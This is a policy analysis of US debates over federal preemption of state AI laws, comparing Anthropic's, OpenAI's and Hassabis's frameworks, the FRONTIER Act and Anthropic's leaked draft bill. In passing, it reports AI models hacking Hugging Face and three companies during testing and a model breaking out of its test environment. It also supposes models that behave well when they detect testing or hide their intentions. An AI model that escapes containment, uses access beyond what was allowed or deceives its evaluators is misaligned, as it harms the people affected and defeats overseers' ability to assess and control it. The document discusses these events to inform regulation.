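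Preemption can also come with strict rules. When food manufacturers wanted Congress to override a wave of state bills on nutrition labels, Congress wrote strict federal rules that states could enforce but not change. In 1967 Congress overrode state limits on car pollution but let California, which had acted first, apply for a waiver. Carmakers had seen no need for national standards until New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress is most likely to regulate when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than any single federal one. If so, state laws give Congress leverage over the industry, and Congress loses that leverage if it overrides them without asking for anything in return.

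There is a good case for one national rule on frontier models. Developers sell them nationally, and the federal government knows more than any state about weapons and foreign intelligence. The lawyer Charlie Bullock thinks that in an ideal world the federal government would do most of the regulating. But in *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) argues that preemption should reach only about as far as the federal rules that come with it. On that view, Congress could override state disclosure laws in the example above, but not the audit requirement.

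### The ten-year moratorium

OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws in March 2025, in a submission signed by Lehane. Lehane (2025) proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government. Participating companies would share what they knew about risks, and in return would be protected from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models, with SB 1047 given as the example. According to the submission, there were 781 AI bills in the states that year. The proposal would have limited state regulation without putting a binding federal rule in its place. OpenAI had called loudly for AI legislation a year or two earlier, as Fortune (2025) pointed out, and most of the top developers had already promised the Biden administration similar cooperation.

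In its own submission, Google asked the government to preempt a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier development. Unlike OpenAI, it wanted a "unified national framework" focused on national security, according to Fortune.

In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law about AI for ten years. The bill included no federal rules to replace those laws. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could pass it without Democratic votes. Senators later cut the ban to five years and exempted laws that don't single out AI. They also changed it so that it would bind only states that took new federal broadband money.

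Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that the ban was a top priority for Meta, although companies left much of the lobbying to trade associations. One of these was INCOMPAS, whose members include Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon (PYMNTS, *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*). OpenAI and Google also pushed for the ban because they thought differing state laws would create legal uncertainty and slow innovation, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

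Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against preempting state AI laws. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported on 30 May that this angered White House staff at a time when most technology companies were courting the administration. Amodei argued against a ten-year moratorium on state laws in the New York Times on 5 June. Quartz quotes him calling it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that he thought could change the world within two years. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the moratorium would leave states unable to act, with no national policy as a backstop. He wanted Congress and the White House to create a federal transparency standard instead.

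The magazine Reason collected replies from critics, including Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank with technology industry backing. Chilson said that Amodei had made state regulation sound milder than it was, because the leading state proposals included audits, liability and even criminal penalties. He said the real choice was between those regimes and a "transparency-only federal floor". But a federal rule that replaces stricter state ones is a ceiling, because it stops states from requiring more.

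Anthropic does fairly well here on the four questions for judging a developer's lobbying. It opposed the ban even though the ban would have freed it, like other developers, from state rules. Its private lobbying matched its public position, which it took while the ban still had a real chance of passing. It also lost goodwill in Washington, although Albergotti thought that looking principled might help it recruit researchers. But no state had yet passed a frontier safety law, so keeping the states free to act placed little burden on the company at the time. Amodei also argued mainly against a ban with nothing in its place. That left open whether he would accept a ceiling that came with a mild federal disclosure law, which is the outcome the example warns about.

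### Who defeated it

The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The opposition was less united than that vote suggests. The White House and Republican leaders in both chambers had supported the ban, so many of the 99 must have voted against it only once it was clearly lost.

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so four of them voting with every Democrat were enough to remove the ban. By 25 June Bloomberg Government had found four with reservations: Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rick Scott and Ron Johnson. Rand Paul told The Texas Tribune (2025) that week that he would support an amendment to strike the ban. Blackburn first tried to weaken it, then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell on the last night to propose removing it.

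The news agency AP gives most of the credit for the ban's defeat to conservatives who distrust large technology companies. Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators campaigned against the ban, as did the Heritage Foundation and children's safety groups. The activist Mike Davis urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators, and texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. AP mentions that "some tech companies" also opposed the ban, but doesn't name Anthropic. The law firm Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) credits attorneys general, civil rights advocates and some Republican senators.

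Anthropic was probably one of many opponents of the ban, which would probably have failed without it. Blackburn was worried about musicians in Tennessee, and Hawley had his own quarrel with the industry. Anthropic had hired several former Biden officials, so it was badly placed to win over senators like these. Albergotti predicted in May that its lobbying would not make much difference. The best argument that Anthropic did matter is that the ban seemed likely to pass until the final days, so even small influences might have counted. Opposition from a leading developer also made it harder to claim that American AI depended on the ban. Senators might have found that useful, but there is no sign that it changed a vote.

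This is mixed evidence for the lesser-evil case. Anthropic took the side a pessimist would want, but the most important federal decision on AI in 2025 didn't depend on a cautious developer's support.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025 through the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Everett's *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (2025) reports that the White House wanted the bill to block state AI rules and that House Republican leaders tried to add language to do this. This attempt failed too. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Push to Block State Rules* attributes the renewed pressure to technology companies as a group, so the episode is weak evidence about any one developer.

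Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December that directed his administration to list state AI rules for the attorney general to challenge and threatened states with the loss of broadband funding, according to AP. The order could not cancel a state law by itself. OpenAI had made the same point in March, when it requested preemption in a submission and wrote in a footnote that overriding state laws "will require an act of Congress". The National Law Review suggested that this footnote might be used against the order in court.

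The order did not stop the main state laws on frontier AI. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act the same month, SB 53 took effect on 1 January, and Illinois passed its audit law the following spring. OpenAI joined Anthropic in welcoming the RAISE Act, so by then it was evidently willing to accept state rules that were mild and similar to one another. The order needed no vote, so Google and Meta could have benefited from it without lobbying for it in public.

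### Preemption in exchange for federal rules

In 2026 supporters of preemption began to offer more federal regulation in return. One proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, combined preemption with a duty of care for AI developers and mandatory plans for catastrophic risks. The National Law Review described these requirements as part of a set of overlapping regimes.

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require outside audits of large developers twice a year. In return, it would bar states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that this is narrower than a ban on all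 state AI laws. But it covers the laws that pessimists care about most, and because it bars enforcement, it would probably suspend SB 53 and the Illinois act as well as prevent new laws.

This ceiling is harder to judge than the one in the example because the federal rule is not obviously weaker than the state laws it would replace. Its audits would be twice as frequent as those in Illinois, which don't begin until 2028. But it would block the Massachusetts proposal for an evaluation every 120 days, along with anything else a state might propose before 2029. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement that the draft turns the current floor into a federal ceiling and called preemption a "generational mistake", ArcaMax reported. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, had earlier asked for a strong federal floor that included bans on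 the most dangerous uses of AI.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, praised the draft. Days earlier, the group's non-profit affiliate had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet technology executives. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) lists Google among the companies on the programme that were lobbying for preemption.

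OpenAI had published its own federal framework two days before the draft. The company now accepted obligations for developers, a real change from the voluntary scheme of 2025, but it still wanted Congress to override the states. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) complained that the framework specified preemption "far more fully" than the tests, thresholds and assessors those obligations would depend on. If Congress enacted the plan as written, state rules could disappear before anyone had worked out how to apply the federal ones.

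Anthropic responded on 10 June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, while Trump was pressing Congress to supersede state rules. The company opposed any preemption unless Congress passed a law "at least as strong as" the framework it published that day, which included independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models. It also wanted preemption to be "surgical", so that states could still legislate on matters such as child safety and consumer protection. Sunil (2026) noted in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and was close to a $1 trillion valuation, so it had far more to lose from strict rules than it had a year earlier.

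That position uses state laws as leverage, which the history of preemption suggests is sensible. But it also means that Anthropic would let Congress bar states from regulating frontier safety if the federal law were good enough, with Anthropic's own framework as the standard. The federal bill that Anthropic drafted, which later leaked, also has a preemption clause. A pessimist who thinks the framework is too weak would worry that Congress might adopt it and leave it unchanged for years while the states can't act.

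By September the main negotiations were in the Senate, among Majority Leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their plan would give developers a duty to guard against catastrophic risks and would override state AI laws, but they had published no text. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered the plan the most likely route to a federal law that year but expected it to be hard to pass, because the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. They have little time left, because this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

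### Amodei's position in November 2026

In his November essay, Amodei cited the urgency of the situation in arguing that any federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. This supports state authority more firmly than Anthropic did in June, when it held that a strong enough federal law would justify stopping states from regulating the same safety matters. But "primarily" and "most" leave room for exceptions, and an exception for frontier safety alone would cover most of what pessimists want states to regulate.

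The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, agreed with Amodei on this point. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) would divide regulation between Congress and the states in almost the opposite way from Anthropic's June proposal. Congress could override state rules on subjects like deepfakes, content labels and child safety, while states could still regulate frontier models. This split suits a pessimist better because it protects the rules that might prevent a catastrophe and gives the industry uniformity on the rest.

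Amodei also wants federal law to leave existing liability intact. A developer that failed to take reasonable care would have to pay for the harm it caused, even if it had complied with every AI regulation. OpenAI's 2025 proposal, by contrast, would have given companies liability protection for joining a voluntary scheme. Most American liability law is state law, so a broadly worded preemption clause could weaken it even if Congress didn't intend that. Amodei no longer relies on liability as heavily as Anthropic did over SB 1047. He now rejects the idea that liability alone can make AI safe and wants regulation as well.

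## Proposals for federal testing and power to block models

Five months earlier, on 10 June 2026, Anthropic had published the federal rules it wanted, which went well beyond disclosure. In an essay Anthropic released with them, Amodei explains his earlier caution much as he did over SB 1047, saying that nobody yet knew which rules would work. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure through hacking. He expected biological risks to follow soon. In 2024, he had predicted that detailed rules might start to make sense at about this time.

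The federal government also acted, but without creating new legal duties. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government before new models are released, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The order told several departments to build a classified process for assessing frontier models, and Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes it as a larger intervention in the industry than any before it. Under the testing scheme that followed, developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before trusted commercial partners receive it, Enterprise DNA (2026) reported.

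In practice, officials went further. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Washington restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice that summer because of fears about hacking, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Improvised action gives developers no clear standard to meet, and the next administration could stop doing it, though a pessimist might still be glad that somebody stepped in.

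### How Anthropic's framework would work

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) would regulate any company that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so the rules would reach many recent frontier models that those laws miss. The process has five steps:

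1. The developer tests its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
2. It publishes the results when it releases a significantly more capable model, along with a report on its overall risks every six months. The report also covers any internal models that are substantially riskier than its public ones.
3. An independent evaluator examines the unredacted reports and the developer's most capable models, then publishes a review stating whether it disagrees.
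4. A government agency looks for violations. These include missing reports, an unqualified evaluator, and an evaluation that allowed too little time or access. A finding that the developer's models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards also counts.
5. The agency seeks a remedy. It could fine the developer, forbid it to release more models until it fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

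Anthropic firmly recommends the first three steps but presents the last two as options for legislators. In the strongest version, the agency could impose these remedies itself, while in a weaker one it would have to sue, perhaps with a temporary order if a catastrophe were imminent. Anthropic suggests legislators could begin with a "lighter-touch model" and strengthen it later. Axios makes the proposal sound stricter than it is by describing Amodei as wanting an agency that can block a release immediately, from the first day.

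One of the optional limits would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of a model's danger, which would worry a pessimist in particular. If a model detected that it was being tested and behaved well, the evaluator might clear it, and officials who had other reasons to think it dangerous could not act on them.

Anthropic also wants fines for companies that skip evaluations or fail to report incidents. The fines would rise with repeated violations and worldwide revenue, but Anthropic gives no amounts. The proposal would protect contractors who report dangers, which SB 53 does not, but it copies SB 53's rule that losing control of a model counts as an incident only if someone is killed or injured. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding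 left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's proposed rule would probably not have required it to report the hacks.

In the worked example on lobbying, publicly backing government power to block a developer's own models raised an observer's belief in that developer from 50% to 75%. Anthropic's framework should raise that belief less, because it leaves Congress free to choose a much weaker power. If a company that did not want costly rules had a 40% chance of publishing such a list of options, instead of the 20% assumed for a clear endorsement, belief would rise only to 60%.

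### The comparison with aircraft

Amodei models these rules on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer has to show the FAA that a new airliner design meets the agency's safety standards before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the FAA can ground the aircraft if it later proves dangerous.

Anthropic's framework is weaker than the comparison with aircraft certification suggests, because a developer could publish its own test results and release a model before the evaluator examined it. A law that copied aircraft certification would require approval before release, which is licensing.

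Even a licensing law would work less well for AI than for aircraft. Engineers can test a wing by bending it until it breaks, but researchers have no accepted test for whether people will lose control of a model. Models can also cause harm before release, as when models still in internal testing hacked Hugging Face, whereas an airliner in a hangar endangers almost nobody. And the FAA can ground every aircraft of one type, but no agency can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

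Amodei accepts that the comparison may not hold for long. He thinks the most powerful systems may come to threaten humanity as a whole, as nuclear materials that can be made into weapons do, and that they would then need stricter rules. But he doesn't want to impose those rules before the danger is clear. A pessimist would reply that aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, and that nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

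### What OpenAI and Hassabis proposed

OpenAI published its own federal framework on 2 June. It would turn the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and require the most capable models to be evaluated before they are released to the public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, would evaluate the models once it had enough staff and expertise.

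CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's markup of OpenAI's text, Khan (2026) points out that the rule would therefore bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. Khan suggests giving the agency a limited extension instead, but acknowledges the reasonable argument that OpenAI's approach avoids making one government office the censor of a powerful technology. The developer would also have to publish CAISI's findings and explain its response, and it could still be liable for severe harm.

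In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body like FINRA, the private regulator that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The industry would fund it, and its reviews would be voluntary at first but might later become a condition for selling a model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed an American-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

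| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^25 operations, plus a revenue or spending threshold | The "most capable" models, with no number given | Frontier models that could create catastrophic or strategic risks |
| Tester | Independent evaluators, perhaps a government agency later | CAISI before release; certified private assessors periodically | An industry-funded body under federal oversight |
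| Blocking power | Yes, but legislators choose how strong | None | None at first; reviews could become a condition for selling a model |
| Internal use | Covered in risk reports if a model is much riskier than public ones | Covered by the periodic assessments | Axios describes only reviews before release |
| Preemption | Only if federal law is at least as strict, and only on the same subjects | Yes, for the same frontier safety risks | One national system, not a patchwork of state laws |

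Axios presents the three chief executives as converging. They do converge on outside testing, but they still disagree about what should happen after a bad result. If an evaluator found that a new model could help a terrorist make a virus and that its safeguards were easy to defeat, the developer could, under OpenAI's plan, release it anyway and publish its reasons. Under the early, voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, the developer might never have submitted the model for review. Under the strongest version of Anthropic's plan, an agency could restrict the model, but under the weakest it might only be able to sue for a fine.

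### The FRONTIER Act

Six weeks after Anthropic published its framework, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a bill with a stronger power to stop dangerous models than Anthropic had asked for. They developed it from their June draft. More than 200 state legislators had signed a letter opposing that draft's preemption clause, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and the sponsors narrowed the clause in response.

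The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places developers in three tiers:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also follow a published safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. An outside auditor checks every year that it does.
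- A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a federally licensed verifier. The verifier judges whether the company's precautions are adequate, including those for internal models, and reports to the government at least every six months.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order could last 45 days, and the Secretary could follow it with a 90-day order, renewable if the danger continued. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

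A pessimist would most value the inclusion of "development" in that list, because it lets the government halt a training run. The remedies in Anthropic's framework apply only to deployed models. The bill also treats any loss of control as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, cited OpenAI's breakout that week as a reason for the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Bullock, who had called the June draft "net-negative as written", called this version the best AI safety bill anyone had ever introduced.

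The bill has a serious gap. It keeps the state laws' compute threshold, so the Secretary's orders could not reach the many recent frontier models below it. King and the commentary *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* both point out that officials could raise the threshold but not lower it. States could not fill the gap, because the preemption clause covers safety disclosures, audits and incident reports for AI models of any size.

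The preemption clause, which has no end date, could also leave SB 53 without force long before anything replaced it. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, objects that preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. Developers would not have to publish their first federal frameworks until a year after the bill became law. The first verifier assessments would come later still, because the government must first write rules and issue licences.

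Carson also objects that developers would still decide first whether to release a risky model. Under the bill, their precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expected its model to cure many diseases might conclude that the cures justified a small chance of human extinction, which is the kind of reasoning pessimists most distrust. The verifier could disagree, but the Secretary could issue an emergency order only if the risk was imminent.

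The bill would also bar all federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own procedure. This would protect companies from arbitrary interference but also prevent the government from improvising if the procedure failed.

### How the bill compares with the developers' proposals

In its response to the bill, TechNet, the trade association that had fought SB 53, called the June draft "a constructive starting point". Judging by their own proposals, the developers would each have reason to object to part of the bill. OpenAI would get the preemption it wanted, but also the blocking power it had rejected in June. Hassabis would get private experts under federal oversight, but their reviews would be mandatory from the start. The bill fails Anthropic's own test for accepting preemption, because its compute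 threshold is ten times higher than the framework's and ARI found that it gives whistleblowers no route to report violations. To be consistent, Anthropic would have to ask for changes before supporting it.

The FRONTIER Act is mixed evidence that a cautious developer can win strict rules. Anthropic may have influenced the idea of licensed private verifiers, since King traces it to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. But Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft six days before Anthropic's framework, and one of the sponsors, Scott Peters, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September, so the bill has little time left before this Congress ends.

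### Whether the proposals protect incumbents

On the day Anthropic published its framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. A complicated certification process would require lawyers and security teams, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ and most start-ups do not. Khan similarly criticizes OpenAI's plan, comparing its audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a frontier developer.

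Anthropic answers this objection mainly through the design of its proposed rules. Small companies would be exempt, and one safeguard would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike and let developers challenge its decisions in court. The exemption deals with most of the objection. If an evaluation cost $10 million, a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could pay for it with 1% of that budget. Developers that publish their models' weights have a stronger objection, because they could not withdraw a model if the agency ordered them to. That would put them at a disadvantage to Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, but it also reflects a real difference in risk.

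### What the proposals leave open

Khan's markup shows how much work OpenAI's framework would leave to the government. The framework never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Such definitions can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not decided which incidents companies must report.

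OpenAI also wants the government to track recursive self-improvement, which nobody yet knows how to measure. CAISI would develop the measurements with the developers, using data they supply. Khan thinks this could give companies more lasting influence than the law, because whoever designs the measure helps decide what counts as dangerous. Both companies' plans also depend on qualified private evaluators, and there are very few of them. Khan argues that the government might do better to assess frontier developers itself, since there are only about five.

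Anthropic's framework has gaps too. It doesn't name an agency, say how often the outside evaluations must take place or define "significant risk". Anthropic admits that it is more confident about some parts than others, and a policy paper can reasonably leave choices to legislators. But those choices determine whether an agency could stop a dangerous model. Anthropic also drafted a bill, and a company can try to settle such choices in private by giving legislators a finished one.

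## Anthropic's leaked draft bill

Anthropic sent its draft to a few congressional offices working on AI safety. Politico obtained a confidential copy and published it on 16 October 2026. A company spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Many AI safety advocates disagreed. Within four days Anthropic had told lawmakers it would rewrite part of the text, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

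### How officials would stop a dangerous model

Suppose an evaluator discovers that a new model can guide a terrorist through making a virus. Under the draft, stopping the model would take five steps:

1. The evaluator has already registered with the Commerce Department and certified its own fitness for the job. The developer may pay it, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.
2. Because the risk is imminent, the evaluator reports it to Commerce within 72 hours.
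3. Commerce petitions a federal court and makes its own detailed case that the model is dangerous, separate from the evaluator's findings.
4. A judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge must also consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.
5. If Commerce wins, the court orders the developer to stop releasing or using the model.

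According to *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), the petition would go to the federal district court in Washington, DC. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

Commerce could win only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion of damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

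Anthropic took the numbers from SB 53, a California law that uses them to define which risks a developer has to write about. A high threshold in that law means the public misses some information. Anthropic's draft uses the same numbers to define which dangers the government may stop, so Commerce could not use this power against a model that was likely to kill 40 people.

No AI incident that a company has publicly disclosed would have reached that level, 陈 points out. The power could still be useful, because the draft concerns future harm, and an incident that hurt nobody could show that something much worse was imminent. But Commerce would have to prove the danger was imminent. After the Hugging Face hack, for example, it would have had to persuade a judge that the same models were about to cause a billion dollars of damage. A pessimist would add that a model that hid its intentions might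 give no sign of imminent danger until it acted.

Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and is now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He objected, among other things, that it requires the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Suppose suspending a model for a month would cost the developer and its users $300 million, while leaving it available would carry a 5% chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected damage from leaving it available is $500 million, so the suspension is worthwhile, but the draft would direct the judge's attention only to the $300 million. The judge would already have had to find an imminent risk, and a sensible one would count both harms. But the developer's lawyers could argue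 that Congress had listed the harms it wanted judges to weigh.

### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

The draft looks weaker when compared with the FRONTIER Act, which was already before the House. The two have a similar structure, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the draft a variation on the House bill.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the largest developers | Evaluators that register and certify themselves | Verifiers with a federal licence |
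| Standards for those checks | None, and Commerce could not set any | Commerce writes rules |
| Deadline for reporting an imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, if Commerce petitions | The Secretary of Commerce, by order |
| Grounds | An imminent risk from one of three causes, above the damage or casualty threshold | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Other federal officials | May not suspend a model | May not restrict a model on these grounds except through the bill's procedure |
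| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State laws on disclosure, evaluation and incidents | Preempted | Preempted |
| State orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Barred | No equivalent clause |

Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had praised the FRONTIER Act, focused on the evaluators, predicting that they would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. He had made the same criticism of the Illinois audit law three months earlier in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an essay about the June draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act. The essay recommended that a federal agency have the power to license auditors, revoke their licences and set minimum requirements for their work. Anthropic's draft left this out, although the House bill included it.

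The difference over who can stop a model matters even more. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a model immediately and leave the developer to challenge the order, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would stay in use while Commerce tried to convince a judge. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the developer's chosen evaluator might also be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If a lenient evaluator saw no danger, Commerce would have little evidence to take to court.

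Critics found parts of the draft better than the House bill. Hashim praises its provisions on security inside AI companies and says it has ways of handling containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. A pessimist should value these. But automated research is not among the three grounds for a court order, although Anthropic's framework had listed it as a fourth risk. Commerce therefore could not have stopped a model just because it was dangerously speeding up AI research.

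Hashim concludes that these improvements are small compared with what the draft gives up. Mowshowitz calls the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but he doubts that passing it would have been better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden state laws.

### Preemption and rules that Commerce could not update

The draft would have preempted SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law, but not state laws on child safety or civil rights. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably have made it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

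The clause covered third-party evaluation, so it would also have applied to the Massachusetts evaluation bill, which Anthropic was supporting against OpenAI and Google. If Congress had enacted the draft as written, Anthropic would have helped defeat the state rule that set it apart from its rivals.

Bullock did not object to preempting state rules on frontier safety in itself. In July he called it a "very reasonable compromise" to replace state disclosure, audit and incident laws with robust federal ones on the same subjects. He thinks the federal rules would be more useful, mainly because Commerce could write detailed regulations and raise the minimum quality of what companies publish. He gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. California has no realistic way to make the company give more detail.

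Anthropic's draft would have overridden the state laws but given Commerce little of that power. The department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could have made the rules stricter, which Hashim calls "indefensible" for a company with Anthropic's views on the speed of AI progress. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive the following year. Hashim also quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, who argued more modestly that a law that preempts many state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

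Anthropic itself had asked for that flexibility when it endorsed SB 53.

### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied publicly after the weekend of the leak. He said lawmakers had wanted to see the company's June framework as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like Congress to pass. Mowshowitz, who reprints the statement, accepts that a company may ask Congress for less than it wants. But he thinks that a finished text anchors later negotiations, and that Anthropic was still offering this one in September.

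Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. States would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure that developers can shut their models down. He said Anthropic had included preemption because some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. This is a real constraint, and Bullock's account of the House negotiations supports it, since Obernolte agreed to strong federal rules in exchange for broad preemption. The constraint explains why a draft might override state laws, but not why its federal rules should be weaker than those Obernolte had already accepted.

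Cimino was less apologetic about the courts. He said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the burden of proof shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses it. He also said that the draft left the government's other national security powers and export controls in place. If so, its ban on action by other agencies was narrower than critics feared, and the government could still have restricted a model in an emergency through powers that Congress never designed for AI. He accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the damage threshold.

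Calvin was not satisfied. He published a list of nine complaints about Anthropic, ranging from its spending on automated AI research to the draft bill, and asked what kind of company it was. Amodei answered him at length in October. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better and took responsibility for it, but argued that the company's sacrifices for safety far outweighed Calvin's list. His examples included its support for SB 53 when AI regulation was politically dangerous, and its strong safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic sacrificed a lot in making such choices, though he thinks other considerations compelled several of them. In any case, these choices are evidence about the company's general character and don't make the draft bill any better.

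In early December Amodei returned to the subject in the long post that 凤凰网 translated, where he rejected a critic's article that had called Anthropic inconsistent. The translation doesn't name the critic, but Amodei thanks them and their colleagues for their work on strong guardrails, which suggests the critic works at a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

Amodei writes that several congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative language, and that he told his team to draft it to show that the framework was more than a public gesture. He did not consider the result a full plan, or even a starting point for negotiations. He admits that the team was wrong to package the text like a complete bill and that the preemption clause was too broad. He also says that he never read the draft, and that if it had been a serious attempt to pass a law, he would have read every word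 twice, as he did with SB 1047, and spent weeks discussing it in Washington.

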